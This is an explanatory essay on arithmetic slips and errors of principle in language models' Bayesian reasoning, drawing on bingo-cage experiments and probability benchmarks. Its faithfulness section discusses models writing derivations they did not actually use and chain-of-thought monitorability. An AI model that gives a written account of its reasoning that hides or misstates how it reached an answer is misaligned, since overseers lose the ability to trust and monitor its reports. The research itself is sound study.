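# Calculation errors in language models' probabilistic reasoning, and how far written reasoning shows the computation behind an answer

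## Bayes' rule and reasoning written out in text

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a probability problem, it usually writes out a formula, some fractions, a few products and an answer. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) gave several OpenAI models problems that economists had earlier given to students. GPT-4, a 2023 model, generally picked the right principle, Bayes' rule, but then got the algebra wrong.

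That diagnosis relies on what the model wrote. We therefore need to know how often the arithmetic fails and why, and whether a written solution is good evidence of how the network reached its answer. Both questions require some background on Bayes' rule and on how a model produces text.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis once some new evidence has come in. The *prior* is the probability of the hypothesis before the new evidence counts. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed evidence if the hypothesis is true. The rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis with the evidence taken into account. For two rival hypotheses A and B, exactly one of which is true, and evidence E:

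$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(A)\,P(E \mid A)}{P(A)\,P(E \mid A) + P(B)\,P(E \mid B)}$$

In Bayes' rule for two hypotheses, A and B, the numerator of A's posterior is A's prior times A's likelihood. The denominator adds the same product for B, so the two posteriors sum to one. It is easy to confuse the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, with the posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

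There is a second form of the rule that is often easier to work with. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes the shared denominator and leaves a ratio, the odds of A against B. Taking logarithms then turns the products into sums:

$$\log\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log\frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The *log-odds* of hypothesis A against hypothesis B are the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. By Bayes' rule, the posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Log-odds of zero mean that the hypotheses are equally probable, and positive log-odds mean that A is more probable.

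### One problem worked in full

The problems that Mu and colleagues used go back to experiments that the economists Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether published in the 1990s. Bingo cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, and bingo cage B holds three of each. The experimenter rolls a ten-sided die out of sight and uses cage A if it shows 1 to 3, and cage B otherwise. The experimenter then draws six balls from that cage, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets three N and three G. The task is to say which cage the balls came from.

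A written solution needs six operations.

1. Read the data: the contents of both cages, the number of draws and their outcome.
2. Set the prior. Three faces of the die out of ten select cage A, so the prior is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B.
3. Raise to powers. A draw from cage A gives N with probability 2/3 and G with probability 1/3, so three of each contribute (2/3)³ = 8/27 and (1/3)³ = 1/27. For cage B both factors are (1/2)³ = 1/8.
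4. Multiply. The likelihoods are 8/27 × 1/27 = 8/729 ≈ 0.01097 for A and 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 ≈ 0.01563 for B. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.00329 and 0.01094.
5. Normalise, which means dividing by the sum: 0.00329 / (0.00329 + 0.01094) ≈ 0.231. This is the posterior for cage A.
6. Compare with one half. Since 0.231 is smaller, the better answer is cage B.

8/729 and 1/64 are the probabilities of one particular order of draws. Three N and three G can come in 20 orders, so the probability of getting three of each in any order is 20 times as large in each case (160/729 and 5/16). This factor of 20, the binomial coefficient, multiplies every term of the formula and cancels, so a solution may leave it out as long as it does so for both cages.

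In log-odds, with natural logarithms, the prior contributes log(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.847 and the sample contributes log(512/729) ≈ −0.353. The sum is about −1.20, which converts back to a probability of 0.231. Both terms are negative, so both favour cage B. The prior, set by the die, shifts the log-odds more than twice as much as the sample of balls does.

A solver who only has to name a cage can skip normalising and compare the two products from step 4, and Mu and colleagues accept such solutions as Bayesian. None of the steps is hard, but they involve about a dozen small calculations, and an error in any of them can carry through to the posterior.

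### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the tokens so far. The software picks a next token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 300-token solution takes 300 runs.

Nearly all current models are *transformers*, networks made of a fixed stack of layers. The network uses the same number of layers to produce every token, so it gets no more successive steps of computation for the last digit of a product than for the word "the". Within a run, a layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions in the text, but a result that emerges only at the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a token. For example, once the model has written "8/27", the next run receives 8/27 as input.

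Written intermediate results can serve as working memory because the network takes them as input on later passes. To produce "0.231" immediately after the question, it would have to fit the powers, the products and the division into very few passes through its layers. With 8/27 and 1/27 already in the text, the next step is a single multiplication. If the text contains a wrong fraction, later passes take that as input too, and the error carries forward.

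Theory partly supports this picture. A standard transformer provably cannot solve some problems if it answers at once, such as checking whether two points in a graph are connected. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that writing intermediate tokens first extends what a transformer can compute, and that the size of the gain depends on how many tokens it writes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. Meaningless filler tokens help less, because adding them to the input only lets the network do more computation in parallel, whereas a transformer that reads its own output can carry out more steps in sequence (*Pause Tokens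 Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, 2025).

These theorems concern what a transformer could compute as inputs grow. Six draws from a cage are a very small input, and the theorems don't rule out that a large model could reach "cage B" in one pass and then write a derivation it didn't use to get the answer.

The early experiments are consistent with the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites two of them. In the first, a model with six billion parameters scored 20.6% on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, but only 5.2% after researchers trained it to answer without intermediate steps. In the second, accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1% when the model wrote down its steps. Models this weak are long obsolete, but the size of the gaps explains why writing out steps became common. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens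 are Computer Program Variables* (2025) provides more direct evidence, concluding that an important function of the written tokens is to store intermediate results, as variables do in a program. That evidence is narrow because it comes from two artificial tasks and one small model.

The text that a model writes before its final answer is its *chain of thought*. At first, users had to ask for it. The prompt in the cage experiments asks the model to describe its reasoning "BROKEN INTO SEPARATE STEPS" and to put the final answer at the end. This order matters because steps written after the answer could not have helped to produce it. A *reasoning model* writes a long chain of thought without being asked, because its developers have trained it to do so before it answers. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's o1 and the thinking modes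 of Google's Gemini as examples. The paper's experiments use Qwen 3-4B, a small model that can be set either to write out its reasoning or to answer directly.

### Slips and errors of principle

A *slip* is an arithmetic or algebraic error in a solution that uses the right method. An *error of principle* is the use of a wrong method, such as one that ignores the prior.

Mu and colleagues reprint a response that contains a calculation error. The sample was five N and one G, and the prior for cage A was 0.4. The model set up Bayes' rule correctly, but it left out the factor of 1/3 when calculating (2/3)⁵ × (1/3) and wrote 32/243 instead of 32/729. The remaining steps were correct, but because of the error the odds for cage A came out at 5.62 to 1 instead of 1.87 to 1. The final answer, cage A, was still right.

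Another response is to the problem worked above. The model calculated 8/729 and 1/64 correctly but never used the die, which is an error of principle. It then wrote that 8/729 is the larger fraction and chose cage A. The paper rightly uses this response as its example of ignoring the prior, but the wrong answer came from the comparison. With the fractions in the right order, the same flawed method would have given cage B, the correct choice. The more serious-looking error in a response is therefore not necessarily the one that made the answer wrong.

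The log-odds form offers a way to separate the two kinds without reading any text. Mu and colleagues model a solver's posterior log-odds as

$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot (\text{log-likelihood ratio}) + \beta_2 \cdot (\text{prior log-odds}) + \nu$$

where ν is random calculation error. (The paper's name for the prior term is "log posterior odds ratio", which can mislead.) An exact Bayesian has β₀ = 0, β₁ = β₂ = 1 and no ν. A solver who ignores the prior has β₂ = 0, and one who applies the rule correctly but calculates carelessly has the right weights and a large ν. The researchers can estimate all of these from the answers alone. The separation is imperfect, since a slip that recurs in the same form would look like a wrong weight, and the estimates cannot locate the step that failed. To learn that a model miscalculates likelihoods in particular, someone has to read the solutions.

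### When a text shows the computation behind it

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a chain of thought accurately shows how the model reached its answer. It has three parts. *Reliance* means that the answer depends causally on the written steps, so changing the steps changes the answer. *Completeness* means that the steps include every factor that materially influenced the answer. *Procedural accuracy* means that the steps describe the operations the network performed.

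A text can have one of these three properties and lack another. Suppose the prompt for the cage problem also mentions that a professor guessed cage A. If changing the fractions the model wrote would change its answer, but the professor's guess also influenced the answer and the text never mentions it, the text has reliance but lacks completeness. If the model reaches cage B directly from the prompt and then writes a derivation from the die and the sample, and only those two things influenced its answer, the text is complete but lacks reliance. If the text contains "27 × 27 = 540 + 189 = 729" and later steps use the 729, but the network retrieved 729 as a memorised square instead of calculating it this way, the text has reliance without procedural accuracy.

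Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call a chain of thought complete if, once the chain C is known, the prompt P gives almost no further information about the answer A, which they write as I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. They use "necessity" to mean that the model relied on the chain to reach its answer. They call a chain sufficient if it contains enough to determine the answer, and note that a chain can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, a chain that ends "posterior 0.231, so cage B" determines the answer whether or not the model used it. A transcript alone cannot establish necessity, so experimenters have intervened on chains by cutting them short, removing steps and planting errors, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes.

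*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four jointly necessary conditions for faithfulness. Two of them, causal relevance and causal dependence, together come close to reliance, and the third is completeness. Procedural accuracy has no separate name in the paper, but it falls under the general definition that a faithful text gives a correct causal account of the underlying computation, though it need not report every internal operation. The fourth condition is soundness, meaning that the reasoning is correct by normal standards. The paper also states, inconsistently, that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. Studies of calculation errors should not require soundness, since a text with a slip in it may be a faithful record of a calculation that went wrong. The grading prompt in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025),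 a benchmark for judging individual chains of thought, also separates faithfulness from the correctness of the steps.

Mu and colleagues describe the models' written responses as "a unique window into their 'thought process'" and classify errors by what the responses contain. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought by how heavily they rely on it as an explanation. In 18.6% of them, the main method treats the chain of thought as an account of the model's internal computation. The definition of this category includes diagnosing a model's errors by reading its chain of thought.

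Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later uses 13 to calculate the perimeter without noting the correction. A grader would be right to record an error, but the model did not use the wrong value to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through the text at some point, but accepts that other relevant reasoning may never appear there.

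If a response gives 32/243 where 32/729 belongs, the text is wrong regardless of what the network did. The claim that the wrong fraction caused a wrong posterior requires reliance. Ruling out another cause, such as a hint in the prompt, requires completeness. The strongest reading of the GPT-4 results is that the model has the rule but fails at multiplying. That reading also requires procedural accuracy, because the network may never have carried out the multiplication shown in the text.

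## Counting the errors in urn problems

The urn problems in this research come from a dispute about human judgement. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested people with short character sketches, asking, for example, whether the person described was more likely to be an engineer or a lawyer. Grether objected in 1978 that an experimenter cannot control how much information such a sketch carries. He used balls in cages instead, so that the experimenter would know every probability. Mu and colleagues chose his experiments for that reason. They wanted to give people the best possible chance of reasoning well before comparing them with ChatGPT.

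### The human experiments

The human answers come from 382 people in four experiments. El-Gamal and Grether ran two of them. In the one they published in 1995, 257 students at four Californian universities saw six balls drawn from one of the two cages in the worked example, where the chance of drawing an N is 2/3 for cage A and 1/2 for cage B. In the one they published in 1999, 79 students at the University of Wisconsin did this task on one day and, on another, a version with seven draws and a chance of an N of 0.4 for cage A and 0.6 for cage B. Half of them did the changed version first.

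The change makes an N evidence against cage A instead of for it. In the six-ball task, each N adds log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 to the log-odds for cage A, and each G subtracts 0.41. In the seven-ball task, each N subtracts 0.41 and each G adds 0.41. With a prior of 0.3 for cage A, a Bayesian therefore chooses cage A after five or more Ns in the six-ball task, and after two or fewer in the seven-ball task. The students' choices shifted between the tasks as Bayes' rule requires, so they were using the contents of the cages and not just counting Ns.

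Some of the Californian students earned $10 if they named the right cage in one randomly chosen trial. The Wisconsin students earned $20 for each correct answer in three randomly chosen trials. Nobody found out during the session whether an answer was right.

Holt and Smith (2009), in *An update on Bayesian updating*, asked 22 subjects at the University of Virginia and 24 on the web to report the probability that the sample came from cage A, rather than just choose a cage. They varied how extreme the prior was and used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to reward honest reports. In its usual form, the subject reports a probability p, and the experimenter draws a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is larger than p, the subject enters a lottery with probability r of winning the prize. Otherwise, the subject wins the prize if the sample came from cage A.

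Suppose someone believes the probability is 0.231 but reports 0.5. If r falls between those two numbers, that person gets a bet they think has a 0.231 chance of winning instead of a lottery with the higher chance r. Reporting too low a number can also leave them with the worse chance, so the honest report is best, whatever their attitude to risk. This task is harder to understand than naming a cage, but it shows the experimenter the posterior itself, whereas a named cage shows only whether the posterior was above or below one half.

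People averaged 96% efficiency in these experiments without being good Bayesians. Mu and colleagues found that only about half of them fit the description of a "noisy Bayesian", who weighs the prior and the sample correctly but adds random error. Nearly half of these noisy Bayesians made large random errors. Many of the other people gave too much weight to the sample (which psychologists call representativeness) or to the prior (conservatism).

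*Efficiency* here is the solver's chance of naming the right cage, divided by the chance that a perfect Bayesian would have with the same information. It differs from accuracy because it charges little for a mistake in a close case and a lot for one in an easy case. Some arithmetic for the six-ball task, with a prior of 0.3 for cage A, gives an idea of the scale:

| How the solver chooses | Chance of naming the right cage | Efficiency |
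|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 72.9% | 100% |
| Ignores the balls, always names cage B | 70.0% | 96.0% |
| Ignores the die, goes by the balls alone | 66.3% | 91.0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50.0% | 68.6% |

The efficiency scale starts high, and a solver who makes a basic error of principle can score above 90%. With a prior of 0.5, ignoring the die would not lower the score. Efficiency is therefore a fair measure of how much money a subject would fail to win, but a poor guide to how the subject reasons.

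Mu and colleagues also prove that this tolerance depends on the payoffs. When both kinds of correct answer pay the same, a solver with a wrong posterior can still make the best choice every time, as long as the posterior is on the correct side of 0.5. Only a solver whose posterior is exactly right will make the best choice under every possible payoff scheme. For instance, if naming cage A correctly paid four times as much as naming cage B correctly, the threshold for choosing cage A would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and a solver with the worked example's posterior of 0.231 should name cage A.

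### ChatGPT as an experimental subject

Mu and colleagues gave both kinds of task to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (released in 2022), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024). In the El-Gamal and Grether version, the model writes out its reasoning in separate steps and then names a cage. In the Holt and Smith version, it reports a probability for cage A.

The students differed in training, care and habits of mind, but every copy of GPT-4 is the same network, so the researchers used *temperature* as a stand-in for differences between subjects. Temperature is a setting in the software that picks each token. At temperature T, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to sum to one, and draws a token at random using these new probabilities. When T is near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token.

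This substitute is convenient, but it can distort a count of slips. Suppose the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 and a wrong digit 0.1. The correct digit comes up 98.8% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only 75% at a temperature of 2. The network's calculation is identical in both cases. Some of the slips in a sample of responses may therefore come from the random draw, even where the network gave the right digit the higher probability. Temperature also doesn't reproduce the kind of difference between a student who has studied statistics and one who hasn't.

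GPT-3.5's efficiency was 12% below the human figure in El-Gamal and Grether's task and 22% below it in Holt and Smith's. GPT-4 roughly matched people, and GPT-4o outperformed them in both tasks. In the July 2025 version of the paper, Mu and colleagues reduce the results to one efficiency figure per model, with GPT-3.5 at 75%, GPT-4 at 93% and GPT-4o at 99%, against 96% for people. GPT-3.5's 75% fits the harder, probability-reporting design, and it is a very low score, since a coin toss achieves about as much in the six-ball task when the prior is even.

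GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models. In a limited test in the same study, o1's efficiency was already close to 100%, and Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that advanced large models often give rational answers to tasks about beliefs. The older models are still worth studying closely because their errors were common enough to count and sort.

### Nine possible errors

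An efficiency of 93% could come from weak arithmetic or from a mild bias. To find out which, Mu and colleagues took 500 written responses from each model and had a language model check every response for nine possible errors, marking each as present or absent. Four of the nine bear most directly on the diagnosis:

| Error in the response | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prior | 82.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
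| Likelihood wrong | 70.0% | 67.8% | 13.6% |
| Posterior wrong | 98.4% | 72.0% | 21.8% |
| Choice goes against Bayes' rule | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the number of responses that ignore the prior drops from 412 to 7, while the number with a wrong likelihood barely changes, from 350 to 339. GPT-3.5 got likelihoods wrong about as often as GPT-4, but it also usually ignored the prior. Its two error counts add up to 762 across 500 responses, so at least 262 responses must contain both errors. GPT-4 is usually summarized as a model that can apply Bayes' rule but makes calculation errors. GPT-3.5 already made those errors, and they dominate in GPT-4 because the other error has nearly disappeared.

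The row for posteriors is a less reliable measure of calculation errors, because a response that ignores the prior will usually reach a wrong posterior even if every multiplication is right. This alone accounts for much of GPT-3.5's 98.4%. The likelihood doesn't involve the prior, so an error in it is better evidence of a failed calculation.

GPT-4o made 68 likelihood errors, a fifth of GPT-4's number, and 109 posterior errors. At least 41 of those 109 responses have no likelihood error, so the mistake or omission came later, when the model had to include the prior and normalise. For GPT-4, the figure is at least 21 out of 360. We only have lower bounds because the published totals don't show how many responses contain both errors. They still suggest that as raising fractions to powers became reliable, a larger share of the remaining errors came from the last few steps.

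Wrong choices are much rarer than wrong posteriors. At least 289 of GPT-4's responses named the right cage with a posterior that the grader marked wrong, which can happen because the choice depends only on whether the posterior is above or below one half. The same row of the table also suggests that calculation errors, as well as the missing prior, caused some of GPT-3.5's wrong choices. In the six-ball task with a prior of 0.3, someone who ignored the die and calculated perfectly would choose wrongly only after a sample of exactly four Ns, which occurs 26% of the time. GPT-3.5 chose wrongly in 35.2% of its responses. This comparison is approximate, because the exact expected rate depends on the mix of priors in the trials.

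### What the errors look like on the page

Mu and colleagues reprint several graded responses. One uses the right method but gives the likelihoods of the two cages as 0.00324 and 0.00307 instead of 0.00829 and 0.00553. (The correct values are 0.4³ × 0.6⁴ and 0.4⁴ × 0.6³, so the sample had seven balls, although the paper describes the graded trials as six-ball ones.) If both values had been too small by the same factor, the error would have cancelled in Bayes' rule, as the binomial coefficient does. But they are 39% and 56% of the correct values, so the ratio between them falls from 1.5 to about 1.06. The response therefore loses most of the evidence in the sample, though it still names the correct cage.

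The response discussed earlier ignores the die and calls 8/729 larger than 1/64. A grader has to mark it for a missing prior and a choice that contradicts Bayes' rule. A reader who sees only those two marks would naturally attribute the choice to the missing prior rather than the misordered fractions, because the marks record which errors are present but not which ones affected the choice.

A third response arrives at a posterior of 2612736/4200459 for cage A and then names cage B. The numbers fit a six-ball trial with a prior of 0.7 and a sample of three Ns and three Gs. The exact posterior there is

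$$\frac{2612736}{2612736 + 1594323} = \frac{2612736}{4207059} \approx 0.621$$

The model's fraction is about 0.622, so it seems to have made a small mistake in adding up the denominator. This mistake doesn't affect the answer, which depends only on whether the fraction is above one half. The model went wrong in the next step, when it used the fraction to make a decision. Perhaps it had trouble comparing a ratio of two seven-digit numbers with one half without first converting the ratio to a decimal, but we can't tell from the response.

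The term "algebraic error" covers multiplying incorrectly, putting two fractions in the wrong order, and computing an accurate enough posterior but then writing down the wrong cage. The multiplication mistake is the only one that a calculator would certainly have prevented.

### How far the grading can be trusted

The percentages depend on the grader's rules, one of which counts a missing calculation as an error. A model can validly skip the posterior by comparing the two products, so some of the 72.0% and 21.8% in the posterior row may come from this shortcut. Similarly, a response that states a formula and jumps to the answer would add to the likelihood row without containing any false number.

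The grader compares values at two decimals, which has the opposite effect. This is sensible for posteriors, and it would pass the harmless 0.622, but it is very coarse for likelihoods. The probability of a particular order of draws is often around 0.01, and everything from 0.005 to just under 0.015 rounds to 0.01, so a model could be wrong by a factor of nearly three and still match. If the model includes the binomial coefficient, its likelihoods in the worked example become 0.22 and 0.31, and two decimals are enough to catch an error of a few per cent. The strictness of the rule therefore depends on whether the model includes the coefficient, even though both ways of writing the solution are equally good.

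The published totals don't show which effect is larger. Because the same rules applied to both models, neither effect can easily explain away a drop as large as the one from 67.8% to 13.6%, unless GPT-4o also wrote out its likelihoods far more often than GPT-4. The absolute figure for GPT-4 is much less certain than the drop.

There is also the matter of who did the grading. The paper is inconsistent about which language model served as grader, which makes the exercise harder to repeat. For GPT-4o, Mu and colleagues checked the model grader against a human on one of the nine errors, a final decision that contradicts the response's own calculation. The human found it in 14% of responses, and the paper's headline figure from the model grader is 4.6%. The two percentages come from different sets, though. The human read 50 responses, and on the same 50 the model grader found 8%. So the disagreement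 is between seven responses and four. (The paper's footnotes also contradict each other about this check, but the counts in one of them fit the 14%.)

The human count of seven is only slightly higher than the model grader's four, and the sample is small. With 50 responses, a count of seven is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 26%. The grader's lower count is still worrying, because the grader apparently missed some contradictions between a posterior and the cage named beneath it, which ought to be among the easiest errors to spot.

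GPT-4o chose against Bayes' rule in 46 of 500 responses, and the model grader found contradictory decisions in 23. If the grader missed as large a share across all 500 as it seems to have missed in the 50, the true number of contradictory decisions would be around 40. The two sets may not coincide, because a decision that contradicts the computed posterior can be correct by accident when that posterior is on the wrong side. Still, a good part of GPT-4o's wrong choices may come from the final comparison rather than from an error in computing the posterior.

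### Measuring error from the answers alone

Mu and colleagues' second method uses the log-odds equation given earlier, where β₁ is the weight on the sample, β₂ is the weight on the prior, and ν is random miscalculation. This method doesn't depend on the written steps or on anyone's grading of them. The weights also show biases milder than ignoring the prior altogether. A solver gives the prior too little weight relative to the sample when β₂ is somewhat smaller than β₁, and too much when β₂ is larger.

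In the December 2025 revision, Mu and colleagues explain how a posterior with such errors in it turns into a choice. Write Π for the posterior for cage A that the solver arrives at, including the miscalculation ν. The chance that the solver names cage A is

$$P(\text{names } A) = \int \frac{1}{1 + \exp\{R\,(1 - 2\Pi(\nu))/\sigma\}}\;\phi(\nu)\,d\nu$$

where R is the reward for a correct answer, σ is the size of a separate random disturbance at the moment of choosing, and the integral averages over all the miscalculations the solver might make. If Π is exactly one half, the fraction is one half as well. If R/σ is 10, a solver with Π = 0.48 names cage A 40% of the time, and a solver with Π = 0.231 does so about 0.5% of the time.

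The equation thus allows for two kinds of random error. The miscalculation ν makes the posterior wrong, and the disturbance at the moment of choosing makes a solver pick the wrong cage after a sound calculation. Mu and colleagues include the disturbance because of the contradictory GPT responses. The response that gave cage A a probability of 0.622 but chose cage B is an example of this second kind of error.

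To estimate these quantities, the researchers assume that subjects fall into a few types, each with its own weights and noise, and find the values that make the observed answers most probable. Mu and colleagues report two types for each GPT model. The middle column below gives the standard deviation of ν for each type. The last column gives the chance that noise alone would make a solver with perfect weights favor cage A in the worked example, where the correct log-odds are −1.20. This calculation assumes that ν is normally distributed.

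| Model | Size of ν, by type | Chance of a posterior on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.8 and 2.1 | 33% and 28% |
| GPT-4 | 0.8 and 1.6 | 7% and 23% |
| GPT-4o | 0.4 and 0.0025 | 0.1% and practically 0% |

The ranking is the same as in the graded responses. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is the best evidence in the study that miscalculation declined. One of GPT-4o's types calculates almost without error, with a ν of 0.0025, which would move a posterior of 0.5 to 0.5006.

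The two methods disagree about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which got likelihoods wrong in nearly the same share of responses even though GPT-3.5's noise is well above GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 may have made bigger errors, since the count doesn't include their size. Or it may have used the prior in some responses and not in others. The equation has only one set of weights per type, so part of that inconsistency would be counted as noise, although it has nothing to do with arithmetic.

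Temperature, which controls how randomly the software samples its output, is a further complication. When one network produces two types of subject and one type is noisier than the other, random sampling may explain part of the difference.

The noise figures also need some care when the data consist only of choices, because the noise can then be estimated only relative to the weights. If a solver always names the cage with the higher posterior, doubling β₁, β₂, β₀ and ν together keeps the sign of the log-odds and so changes none of the choices. Holt and Smith's design avoids this problem because a reported probability gives the size of the log-odds directly. In El-Gamal and Grether's design, separating the noise from the weights depends on the form assumed for the disturbance at the moment of choosing.

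GPT-4's estimated weights on the prior and on the sample were still unequal. If it had applied Bayes' rule correctly with only random noise, both weights would be one, so the answers indicate a remaining bias. The graded responses hardly show this bias, since only 1.4% of them left out the prior. One explanation is that GPT-4 wrote the right formula but still gave more weight to one source of information. The other is a recurring calculation error, which would also appear in the equation as a wrong weight. For example, the error in the response with 0.00324 and 0.00307 reduced the log-likelihood ratio from 0.41 to 0.05, and regular errors of that kind would lower the estimated weight on the sample.

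## When the principle goes wrong instead

The cage problems state the prior, the contents of both cages and the two hypotheses, and they look like textbook exercises on Bayes' rule, so a solver has little to do except calculate. GPT-4's errors on them may have been mostly calculation slips because it had mastered the method, or because the problems supply so much of it.

To decide between these explanations, researchers need to tell slips from errors of principle on other tasks, ideally without grading every solution by hand. Four tests can help:

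- Keep the structure of the problem and make the numbers easy. Suppose a fair coin selects the cage, cage A holds three Ns and one G, cage B holds one N and three Gs, and a single draw gives an N. The posterior for cage A is 3/4. A model that gets this wrong probably has the wrong method.
- Supply a calculator, or let the model write code that a computer runs. Slips should disappear and errors of principle should stay.
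- Supply the formula or a worked example. Errors of principle should become rarer, and slips should stay.
- Compare the errors across many problems. Random slips should scatter around the right answer, while a wrong method should push answers the same way each time.

These tests are imperfect. A repeated calculation error also biases answers in one direction, which is why GPT-4's unequal weights were hard to interpret. A model that writes code may set up the problem differently, so using code can change the method as well as the arithmetic.

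### Where a calculator helps

The clearest evidence comes from *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024), which varied the size of the problem and the help the model received. Its dataset, BLInD, has problems with two to ten yes-or-no events. Events have names such as "grey event", so background knowledge is useless, and the text states every probability needed. In one example, event G is true with probability 0.40, and event P is true with probability 0.22 if G is true and 0.87 if G is false. The probability of P is then 0.40 × 0.22 + 0.60 × 0.87 = 0.61. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.01 of the true value.

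Nafar and colleagues gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 100 problems of each size, along with three worked examples. In one condition, the model wrote out its own calculation. In another, it wrote Python code for the calculation, and a computer ran the code. In a third, it only translated the probabilities and the question into ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic logic, and the ProbLog software did all the inference.

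| Events in the problem | Model calculates | Python calculates | ProbLog does the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 64% | 86% | 98% |
| 4 | 36% | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | 25% | 58% | 100% |
| 6 | 22% | 50% | 96% |
| 8 | 7% | 21% | 97% |
| 10 | 7% | 7% | 96% |
| Average, all nine sizes | 29% | 48% | 98% |

The two-event problems are the closest to the cage problem, and GPT-4's errors on them look like slips. Worked examples made almost no difference (79% without them, 78% with them), so the model wasn't missing the method, and using Python removed every error. Python didn't remove any of GPT-4's errors on the ten-event problems. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, shows the same pattern. Python raised its score from 63% to 100% on two events, but only from 5% to 8% on ten.

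GPT-4 failed on the large problems because it had trouble reducing a large network to the right series of sums, not because it misread the problems. When Nafar and colleagues asked it only to list the probabilities, or only to say which event depends on which, it was right every time at every size. It could also write a program that simulates all the events thousands of times and counts the outcomes, and this method averaged 94%.

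A chain of ten events, each depending on the one before, shows why this is hard. To find the probability of the last event, a solver can list every combination of the other nine, which gives 512 products of ten factors each. The solver can also work out the probability of the second event, use it to get the third, and so on, which takes nine short steps. Both methods are correct, but only the second is practical on paper. Nafar and colleagues capped the model's output at 1,500 tokens, so a solution that listed every combination would have been cut off.

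Losing track of the branches in a 512-term sum is closer to an error of principle than to a slip, because the fault lies in the plan for the calculation and a calculator wouldn't fix it. It doesn't fit either category well, though, since someone who makes this mistake hasn't forgotten probability theory.

The wrong answers in BLInD were usually far from the right ones. Widening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.05 hardly changed the scores, so rounding can't be the main cause. Larger slips are still a possible cause, such as the missing factor of 1/3 that tripled the odds in one of Mu and colleagues' examples.

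### Realistic networks

QUITE, a benchmark from Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2024), replaces the coloured events with published probability networks from fields such as medicine, car insurance and weather forecasting. The test problems average six variables, many with more than two possible values, and about 27 probability statements. GPT-4-Turbo answered 36.7% of the 230 test questions correctly, and only 37.1% when prompted to build the network, identify the type of question and calculate step by step.

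Schrader and colleagues read the models' solutions and report frequent mathematical errors, both in rounding and in calculation. In other cases the models declined to answer because of the mathematical complexity. This supports the diagnosis of slips, but the paper gives no counts, and its scoring rule exaggerates the rounding errors by requiring answers to be within 0.01% of the true value. The posterior in the worked cage problem is 0.23136, so an answer of 0.231 would count as wrong.

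But rounding can't explain most of the shortfall. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's root-mean-square error was 0.326, compared with 0.363 for always answering 50%. The correct answers contribute almost nothing to the 0.326, so the root-mean-square error among the wrong answers must be about 0.41, which means that many of them are far off, though some may be close.

A second version of QUITE replaces the percentages with phrases such as "almost no chance". GPT-4-Turbo then got only 8.7% of the answers exactly right, which is unsurprising because such phrases don't specify exact percentages. But its root-mean-square error rose only slightly, from 0.326 to 0.341. Exact numbers therefore helped the model on the questions it could fully solve but made little difference to its overall error.

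The prompted models did best on questions that go from a cause to its effect. They failed on questions that go from an effect back to its cause, and on "explaining away", where the solver knows an effect and one of its causes and has to judge how likely another cause is. Schrader and colleagues suspect that training text describes causes leading to effects more often than the reverse.

The cage problem also requires reasoning from effect to cause, because the solver infers the cage from the balls, and GPT-4 usually chose the right principle. The failures in QUITE suggest that this success depends on a recognisable format. Reasoning from effect to cause also takes more arithmetic than reasoning from cause to effect, because the solver has to normalise, so comparing the two kinds of question doesn't isolate the choice of method.

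### Easy numbers and a misleading story

In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), Avena, Bet and Busoni used problems that many models get wrong even though they can do the arithmetic. They tested models from eight companies, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1, each with and without extended reasoning. The average score was 0.96 on 50 exercises from a university textbook, but 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems. The best score on the counterintuitive problems was 0.84, from ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning.

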